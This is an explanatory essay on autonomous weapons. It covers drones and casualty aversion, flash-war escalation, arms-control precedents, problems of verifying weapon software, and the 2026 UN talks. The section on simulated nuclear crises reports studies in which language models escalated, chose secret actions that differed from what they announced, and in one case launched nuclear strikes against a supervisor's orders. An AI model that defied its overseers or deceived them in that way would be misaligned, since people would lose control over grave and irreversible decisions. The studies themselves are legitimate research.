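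Exercises cannot reproduce everything that happens in war, so an army would also have to investigate its real strikes. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after AI-assisted targeting causes grave civilian harm. Such a rule would have required the Pentagon to examine the other targets from the same database before striking any more of them.

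## Whether war without soldiers at risk comes more easily

Fear of death may restrain governments as well as soldiers. A president who sends infantry abroad expects some to die and voters to blame him. If he can send machines instead, he has less reason to hesitate. Experiments suggest that the public may support an attack slightly more readily when no soldiers are at risk, and that officials retaliate less for a lost machine than for a lost crew. Nearly all these experiments concern remotely operated drones, not autonomous ones.

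### How casualties restrain leaders

Casualty aversion is the public's reluctance to support military action in which its own soldiers will die. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) traces much of the research on it to the political scientist John Mueller. He found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, quickly after the first losses and more slowly later. Leaders can anticipate this reaction. NATO fought over Kosovo in 1999 without ground troops, hoping to lose nobody.

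A simple bargaining model explains how the losses from war could help to prevent it. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points and each has an even chance of winning it by force. Each would lose 20 points by fighting, whoever won. Each can therefore expect 50 − 20, or 30, from a war, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 30. If machines cut one state's losses to 5, it can expect 45 from fighting and will demand at least that much.

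The two states can still reach a deal, but there is less room for mistakes. If the state with the machines wrongly thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will demand 75, while its rival will give up no more than 70. With its soldiers at risk, it would have demanded only 60, and the same overconfidence would not have caused a war.

Voters may be less sensitive to casualties than this suggests. Walsh and Schulzke cite Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, who found that Americans care about casualties but care more about whether a war will succeed. Other research they discuss found that support for the American intervention in Somalia had already fallen before the 1993 battle that killed 18 soldiers and is often blamed for the withdrawal.

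### What surveys find about drones

Walsh and Schulzke measured the effect of drones by giving a representative sample of 1,000 American adults a fictional news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. In one version the United States planned to attack with drones, which would put no American personnel at risk. In the others it planned to use crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Respondents rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack".

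The odds of choosing the highest rating were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. If 40 per cent of people gave the drone attack that rating, about 32 per cent would give it to the paratroopers. The margin of error runs from about 4 to 46 per cent, so the true difference could be close to nothing or much larger. In a second sample of 1,202 online volunteers, the odds were 35 to 37 per cent lower. Neither sample clearly preferred drones to crewed aircraft, probably because Americans are used to wars in which the enemy can rarely shoot down a plane.

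Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, found similar results in an earlier experiment that tested 12 stories on more than 3,000 people. Each story paired one of three kinds of attack with one of four reasons for attacking, such as fighting terrorism or stopping mass killings. Using drones instead of ground troops changed support by about as much as support differed between men and women. A change of that size would not make an unpopular war popular, but it could matter when the public is almost evenly divided.

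Some critics worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else would suffer the consequences. To test for it, Walsh and Schulzke wrote a story in which American forces planned to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge against militants. Half the respondents read that alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi troops, would probably work, and half read that they probably would not. If drones made people careless, a good alternative would not have reduced support for a drone strike. But respondents who read about good alternatives were 10 to 20 per cent less likely to support the attack, whether it involved drones, aircraft or ground troops.

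Even the small preference for drones may come from the way the stories were written. Leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so readers told that the president chose drones may guess other things about the conflict. McDonald and Walsh (2020) repeated the research in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* with stories in which the weather determined the choice of weapon. Support for drones and ground troops no longer differed in any of their three experiments.

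These results are fairly good evidence against the idea that drones make the public eager for war, but weaker evidence about governments. Leaders may take advantage of the public's inattention without needing its support, and a survey cannot measure that inattention because it makes respondents think about the attack. Barack Obama won office promising to bring troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, then greatly expanded drone strikes in his first term with little criticism from Congress. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps argue that leaders who put no soldiers at risk may no longer need popular permission to fight.

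Making drones autonomous would add little to this problem, because their pilots are already safe, as Walsh and Schulzke point out. Robots that could replace infantry might make a bigger difference. A government can bomb a city with remotely operated drones, but it needs soldiers to occupy it, and the prospect of losing thousands of them is a strong reason not to try. Walsh and Schulzke add that easier intervention could sometimes be good, for instance if it led a government to stop a massacre it would otherwise have ignored.

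Researchers could learn more by giving the same scenarios to legislators and defence officials. They could also compare how often states used force before and after they acquired armed drones. They would need a comparison group of similar states without drones, because a government may buy drones when it already expects to fight.

### When the enemy destroys a machine

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that drones make governments readier to use force, but argues that they also make each incident less likely to grow into a larger conflict. He tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) with war games in which national security professionals responded to a crisis where the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. According to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes,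 while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

Such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. If four teams had played each version and the type of aircraft made no difference, all four teams that retaliated would have been in the crewed version only once in 70 times. But players in a war game do not have to face angry voters or a dead pilot's family, so the games may understate how strongly a real government would react to losing a crew.

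The results fit a real case from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, at a time of high tension between the two countries. President Trump said he had been ready to strike three sites in response, but called off the attack ten minutes beforehand after a general told him about 150 people would die. He thought this was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that, because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a wider war.

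Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. American aircraft struck an Iranian-backed militia two days later, and within about a week an American drone had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. A crowd had also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, so the contractor's death was not the only difference between the two crises. Still, the comparison supports Lin-Greenberg's view that governments treat the loss of a person differently from the loss of a drone.

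If drones cause more incidents but each is less likely to lead to war, the total risk of war could rise or fall. Suppose crewed aircraft cause ten incidents in a decade, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war is then 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If drones cause 40 incidents with a 1 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one war is 33 per cent, but with 60 incidents it is 45 per cent. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, expects drones to make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate, but this does not establish which effect is larger. A record of every time one state shot down another's drone or crewed aircraft, including the incidents that led to nothing, would help to estimate how often incidents occur and how likely they are to escalate.

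His argument also applies only when all the losses are machines. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a warship for a target and kills 50 sailors, their government will have as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had done it. Researchers could run the same war games with a weapon that kills people by mistake, and vary whether the players learn that software chose the target.

### Flash wars

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can stop them. Lin and colleagues warn that people might be unable to halt a chain of events among autonomous weapons, as happened with the power grid in 2003. A fallen tree set off a series of automatic shutdowns that left tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada without electricity.

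Suppose two navies program their ships to answer each missile automatically, two seconds later, by firing two at the ship that launched it. If a faulty sensor makes one ship launch a single missile by mistake, the replies will be 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the ships will have launched 63 missiles after ten seconds. That is too little time for an officer to understand what is happening, let alone call the other side.

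The doubling in this example comes from the rule for replying, and speed only prevents anyone from interrupting it. A ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles but needs an officer's order to fire back gives the other ship no attack to answer. Navies can therefore keep most of the benefit of automatic defence without risking a flash war, provided that they keep it separate from automatic retaliation. That separation is harder with weapons that defend themselves by attacking the launcher.

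Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, ran a war game for the American think tank RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A single game shows only that this is possible, and they recommended playing more scenarios and evaluating new weapons for their potential to escalate conflict. DefenceTalk's *Future of War Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* summarises another of their points, that deterrence used to be mostly about people understanding other people. A captain who fires a warning shot expects another captain to recognise it as a warning, but software may classify it as an attack.

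Lin-Greenberg's results don't contradict the RAND game, because in his study people decided how to respond to the lost aircraft. The absence of deaths can restrain a government only if someone has time to notice it before the government responds. A separate RAND study gives some reason to doubt that speed alone would start a war. It found that individual technologies typically enable failures of deterrence but are not their main cause. Two states with no quarrel would probably stop and investigate after an accidental exchange of fire, but two that already expected war might not.

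Armies could estimate how often false alarms would lead to an exchange of fire by running their weapons' software against a simulated enemy thousands of times, with false alarms added. They could repeat the test with a rule that requires a person to approve any response. The results would depend on how well they had guessed the enemy's software, since rivals are unlikely to share it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

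Generals and ministers could also take advice from software that has no life to lose. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, play national leaders in simulations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. They add that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's orders.

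In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents could occasionally replace a model's choice with a more extreme one.

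| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances for each model, counting both sides when it played itself, so the last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and reached all-out war both times because the accident rule made its choices more extreme. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, but this figure includes alerts and posturing, so it does not measure how often weapons were used.

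Eight of the 30 actions gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of their choices. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, Nikita Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba and John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. Both men knew that a nuclear war could kill them and their families, though nobody can know whether they would have compromised without that fear.

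GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of the games without a deadline, but in all of those with one. Fear of death cannot explain the difference, because the model had no more of it in the first group than in the second. The games therefore do not support the conclusion that leaders who fear nothing will use nuclear weapons. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without, so it is hard to say how much the deadline itself mattered.

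The design may have encouraged escalation too. Some scenarios included a warning that a state could lose its allies if it backed down, and one of the leaders the models played had a reputation for taking risks. There were also no human players for comparison. Payne mentions a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But human players in a war game don't expect to die either, so fear of being killed cannot explain that difference.

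Payne's games are better evidence about relying on current models for advice. A minister who asked one of these models for options might never see a concession among them, and automation bias could make her less likely to think of one herself. A machine that would not back down might also be useful for making threats. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. That loss of control would be disastrous if the threat failed.

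A better test would have experienced officials and language models play the same scenarios many times. Researchers could vary the deadline on its own, remove the descriptions of risk-taking leaders, and tell some players that their own families live in the target city. If that last change made the officials more cautious but not the models, it would suggest that personal danger restrains people in a way that software does not reproduce. It would still be weak evidence about a real crisis, because the officials would know their families were safe.

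### Soldiers who refuse to fire

A ruler who wants protesters shot needs soldiers who will do it. In February 1917, by the Russian calendar, Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison of Petrograd to suppress demonstrations. Soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on a crowd and killed dozens. The next morning they refused to go out again, killed an officer and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them. By that night tens of thousands had mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Many of the soldiers were recent conscripts who sympathised with the crowd and dreaded going to the front, so their fear, as well as their pity, helped to restrain the tsar.

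Soldiers' ability to refuse orders often fails as a check on violence. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and he later went to prison. The army still entered the city and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Soldiers also fear punishment, which usually gives them a strong reason to obey.

Robots would make it easier for a ruler to do without reluctant soldiers. Lin and colleagues list controlling potentially hostile crowds as one job military robots could do. Suppose a ruler could clear a square with either 1,000 soldiers or 100 armed robots run by ten operators. If only one in fifty of those soldiers is willing to fire on the crowd, he has 20 willing people, far too few to clear the square themselves but twice as many as he needs to run the robots. The operators would also be too far away for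 protesters to plead with them. Remotely operated robots would be enough for this, but autonomous ones would need even fewer willing people.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, using something like Arkin's ethical governor. A ruler could not frighten such a machine into obeying, the way he might frighten a general. If every robot had this safeguard and nobody could remove it, protesters might be safer facing robots than soldiers.

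But the ruler would control the people who maintain the rule. Arkin's two-key safeguard would not help, because a dictator could appoint both key-holders. He could also leave the rule in place and declare the protesters armed rebels, whom the rule might allow the robots to attack. A foreign manufacturer could keep one key, but few governments would buy weapons that a foreign company could disable. Lin and colleagues also list a robot's refusal of a legitimate order among the technology's risks. The safeguard would therefore work best in countries with independent courts, where a government is least likely to order a massacre.

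The robots would still need people to charge, load and repair them, and those people could refuse. But a ruler could replace a few dozen mechanics much more easily than a garrison.

Historians could estimate how much protection people would lose if machines replaced soldiers by counting how often troops refused government orders to fire on crowds, and whether the refusals changed the outcome. They would also have to include cases in which leaders never gave the order because they expected soldiers to disobey, which are much harder to find. The claim that machines could refuse instead is easier to test. A government could give a team of engineers one of the robots, all the keys a ruler could obtain, and a month to make it fire on a simulated crowd. If they succeeded, the rule against firing on crowds would not stop a ruler with his own engineers.

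## Whether states can agree to hold back

States have given up weapons before, sometimes even while their rivals were developing them. But agreements to do so held best when the weapon was of little military use, when outsiders could tell it had been used, and when most people found its use shameful. Autonomous weapons meet these conditions poorly. In November 2026 the states that discuss them at the United Nations gave themselves two more years to write an international instrument, and left open whether it will be legally binding.

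### Three earlier bans

In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although no army was confirmed to have used one in battle. A Chinese company was already offering such a laser, the ZM-87, for export, and until the Pentagon cancelled it that autumn, the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could blind. But armies gave up little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. It would be harder to write such a narrow rule for autonomous weapons, because the computer that steers a drone through its last 500 metres may also be able to choose the target.

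Chemical weapons have a worse record. A declaration of 1899 banned shells that spread poison gas. In 1915 the German army released gas from cylinders, which the declaration did not mention, and by 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but let states keep stocks of it, and many reserved the right to reply in kind. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States had large stocks but did not use them against one another in battle. Gas was not very effective against troops with masks and slowed the attacker's advance, and each side expected the other to retaliate. Italy had used gas against Ethiopians in the 1930s, and Japan used it against the Chinese, because neither the Ethiopians nor the Chinese could retaliate in kind.

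The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession and sending inspectors to check. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Investigators blamed its government for another sarin attack in 2017. The inspectors could not prevent that attack, but they could establish that it had happened because sarin leaves traces in blood and soil.

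The campaign against anti-personnel landmines first went through the CCW, where states decide by consensus and so agreed only to limited restrictions in 1996. Canada then invited willing states to write a complete ban outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. Members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

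Five members have now left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be bound in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is at war. These decisions are good evidence for the competition argument, because once the governments feared invasion by a neighbour that had kept mines, they went back to a weapon they had given up. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, and its foreign minister argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines everywhere. About 160 states remain members.

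### How autonomous weapons compare

| Weapon | Military value | Evidence of a violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Eye injuries | Ban has largely held |
| Chemical weapons | Low against troops with masks, higher against people without them | Traces in blood and soil | Held between the major armies in the Second World War, broken against weaker victims |
| Landmines | Low for most members, high for those that fear invasion | Mines in the ground | Held for most members, five left |
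| Autonomous weapons | High under heavy jamming and against missiles | Usually none at the scene | No ban yet |

Military value seems to matter most in whether states hold back. Stigma did not stop Finland from leaving the mine ban, and visible evidence did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons. But the value of an autonomous weapon depends on its job, so states could give up some kinds more easily than others. A navy would be reckless to give up automatic missile defence, but an army would lose much less by giving up only the weapons that choose human targets by themselves.

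The stigma against autonomous weapons is also weaker than it was against gas or mines. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of children who had lost a leg. A drone causes the same wounds whether a pilot or a program chose the victim. In the nine-country survey, respondents in most countries rated an autonomous defence system, on average, as mildly appropriate.

### Why software is hard to inspect

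Arms inspectors have usually measured physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They point out that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

Suppose an inspector examines a quadcopter with a camera, a small computer and an explosive charge. Its software finds vehicles and draws a box around each one, and the drone attacks only after the pilot selects a box. That night the army installs an update that selects the box with the highest score if the pilot has not chosen one within five seconds. The drone is now an autonomous weapon, but it has the same parts and looks the same in a satellite image.

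The inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A second visit would reveal an update unless the army reinstalled the approved version before she arrived. Armies also don't want foreigners to read their code, because an enemy could use it to deceive the weapon. In September, as the experts in Geneva were finishing their report, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

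A drone's hardware can offer clues about whether a person controlled it, such as the lack of operator controls that engineers reported in Russia's V2U. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a radio link, and inspectors could check for one, but they could not tell from a drone's wreckage whether anyone had been using the link.

### What inspectors could check instead

Limits on how long a weapon operates, how far it goes and what it attacks are easier to check than limits on the software's role in a decision. An inspector can measure a drone's battery, and a drone whose battery lasts 40 minutes cannot search for three hours. If a treaty banned autonomous attacks more than 20 kilometres behind the front, and a drone hit a lorry 60 kilometres behind it while jamming had cut every radio link, investigators would have reason to ask who had chosen the lorry and when. The attacker could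 still answer that a person had marked it before the links failed.

Logs could help test that answer. Each weapon, or the station that launched it, would record the search area, the time limit, the picture and score that led to the attack, and the name of anyone who approved it. Each entry would also contain a code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who changed an old entry would have to change every later one. Once a day the army would give the latest code to a neutral body such as the ICRC. The code would reveal nothing about the fighting, but after a suspicious attack the army could not rewrite its records without being caught.

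Inspectors would not need to read every entry. If 1 per cent of 10,000 attacks broke the rules, a random check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if the log is complete and accurate. A drone that loses its link and then explodes cannot send its last entry, an officer can claim to have approved an attack that she never saw, and an army can keep some drones out of the system. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where cheating gains a state one point, a two-point penalty deters it only if inspectors catch more than half of all cheats. Logs alone probably would not let enemies catch that many. They would be more useful to an army that wanted to prove its innocence, or to allies who wanted to check on each other.

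### From the first talks to the experts' report

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles. These affirm that the laws of war apply to such weapons, that people remain responsible for using them because a machine cannot be held responsible, and that states should review new weapons before fielding them. The principles are voluntary and do not ban any weapons.

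In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the count was more than 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). But under the draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no part had consensus until the whole text did, so a state could still remove a passage on the last day.

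The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Besides giving the working definition, the report affirms that people must exercise control and judgement over these weapons to obey the laws of war, and that they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. It also lists measures to reduce risks, including bias in the software. A week later, the states gave their views of the report at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

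Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that the final text dropped passages requiring autonomous weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable. Ireland added that the text no longer included a call for a new legal review after a weapon had been modified. Norway also regretted the removal of a rule that a person must authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The final text also left out the ICRC's two proposed bans, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that attack people.

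Some of these deletions matter a great deal for verification. Attack logs would provide traceability, and a review after modification would at least require an army to examine the update that made its quadcopter autonomous. The United States said the group needed more time to agree when such reviews should take place, but did not reject them in principle.

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which all UN members can vote, passed a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The resolution could not bind any state. The vote also overstates support for a treaty, since a state can favour negotiating an instrument without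 wanting it to be legally binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

### The November conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, such as campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations.

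Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The wording then changed as follows:

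| When | What the draft would have states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
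| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference accepted the last version early on Saturday 21 November. It gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol as one option. The conference refused to use the word "negotiate", to promise that the result would be binding, or to say that it would contain prohibitions and restrictions. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, nevertheless expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

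Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, A News reports. The text does not exclude one, but the experts could do everything the conference asked of them by recommending voluntary guidelines, and a single state can block anything stronger. The CCW has adopted binding protocols under the same rule, most recently in 2003 on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, but never over the objections of a major power.

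The outcome reflects the consensus rule more than the views of most governments. Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) identifies Russia as the main obstacle and reports that a diplomat told AFP on the last day that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. Løvold blames the United States as well. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying the Guardian's reporting, cites diplomats who thought that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts may be right, since the United States did not need to block a treaty while Russia was doing so.

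### What the governments want

Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. It believes that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war, and it wants each state to decide for itself how people should control them. In November its chief delegate reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

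Russia is right that the law already applies, but a new protocol could settle questions that lawyers still dispute, such as who must verify a target that a weapon chooses after launch.

The United States also prefers to explain existing law. In September it asked for several years of expert work and for voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons. In October it proposed taking five years to write a non-binding instrument. In March its delegation had reportedly tried to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgment and care", a phrase close to the wording of the Pentagon's own directive. Hegseth's belief that speed wins may be another reason to avoid binding limits, though American diplomats did not give it in Geneva.

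China says it would support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that this ambiguity is calculated. China gives up little by it, because it can appear open to a treaty while Russia and the United States prevent one. Israel, which opposes binding rules, said only that the CCW is the right place for the discussion and that the experts' report leaves open what kind of instrument should follow.

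Ukraine has more reason than most states to want autonomous weapons, but LB.ua lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. President Zelensky told the General Assembly in September 2025 that rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He also argued that Russia's invasion had forced Ukraine to develop its drones. These positions are consistent if Ukraine wants limits that bind Russia too, and its suspension of the mine ban suggests it would not accept limits on itself alone.

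Supporters of a treaty argue that general rules leave too much for each army to decide. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to finish negotiating within a year, before armies come to depend on the weapons. The UN human rights office also worries that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that hunt people, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). This last concern should matter to major powers too, because cheap copies of these weapons would threaten them more than armed groups' present arsenals do.

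India and Singapore take positions between the two camps. India said that states live in different "security realities" and that rules should not hold back legitimate research. Singapore also hopes for binding rules but thinks a premature treaty would be ineffective if the states most able to build the weapons stayed out. Press reports conflict about France and Germany. IBTimes UK lists them among at least 50 countries demanding a timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 says they opposed a binding law. France's September statement fits the IBTimes UK report better, because France said the next mandate could be to negotiate.

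### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters could now do what Canada did in 1996 and write a treaty outside the CCW, where no single state would have a veto. States did the same in 2008 to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. According to Cyprus Mail, some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for such a treaty, and Løvold thinks it is the only way left. In September, South Africa warned against moving the talks, arguing that a treaty needs states with different security interests.

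The earlier treaties influenced some states that never joined. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. In 2016 the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions ended production, although the United States had not signed the ban. But this influence was weakest in a major war. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its stocks in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024.

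A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less effect on states that did not join than the mine ban had. Most armies in 1997 could give up mines without much loss, while many now expect to need more autonomy in their weapons. Russia, the United States, China and Israel are among the leading developers, so a treaty without them would not cover many of the weapons it was meant to stop. Poland and the Baltic states recently left the mine ban because Russia had not joined it, so they would be unlikely to accept another limit that Russia had refused.

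Such a treaty could still be worth having if it banned only autonomous weapons that target people. It could forbid members to sell these weapons or their specialised parts, which would make them harder for armed groups to obtain. It would also give members a common standard for attack logs and let them test inspections on one another. None of these benefits requires Russia's cooperation, though protecting soldiers and civilians in a war against Russia would.

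### What would show that restraint is possible

If rivals promise to give up something they don't want, that is weak evidence that they can agree to hold back. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither government had much reason to hand those decisions to AI. A binding American or Russian commitment not to field weapons that search for people on their own would be much better evidence, since both countries could expect to gain from such weapons.

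Behaviour in war would be even more convincing evidence. Suppose Russia used large numbers of V2Us without operators to attack soldiers, and Ukraine could do the same but for two years kept a person choosing every human target. This would show that a state can hold back under severe pressure even when its rival does not. Captured Ukrainian drones would provide some evidence of whether Ukraine had kept a person in that role. If both armies removed the operator as soon as their software was good enough, the competition argument would be much stronger.

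Friendly states could test now whether inspectors can detect autonomous software in drones. One army would secretly install it on 10 of 100 drones and let an ally's inspectors choose 20 to examine. A random choice would include at least one altered drone about 90 per cent of the time, so the exercise would mainly test whether the inspectors recognised the software. The states should repeat it with access to logs, with advance warning of the visit and with a team trying to hide the changes. If inspectors found the software in most trials, governments could no longer reject a treaty solely because nobody can verify it. If they nearly always missed it, negotiators would do better to limit batteries, ranges and types of target than to write rules about software.
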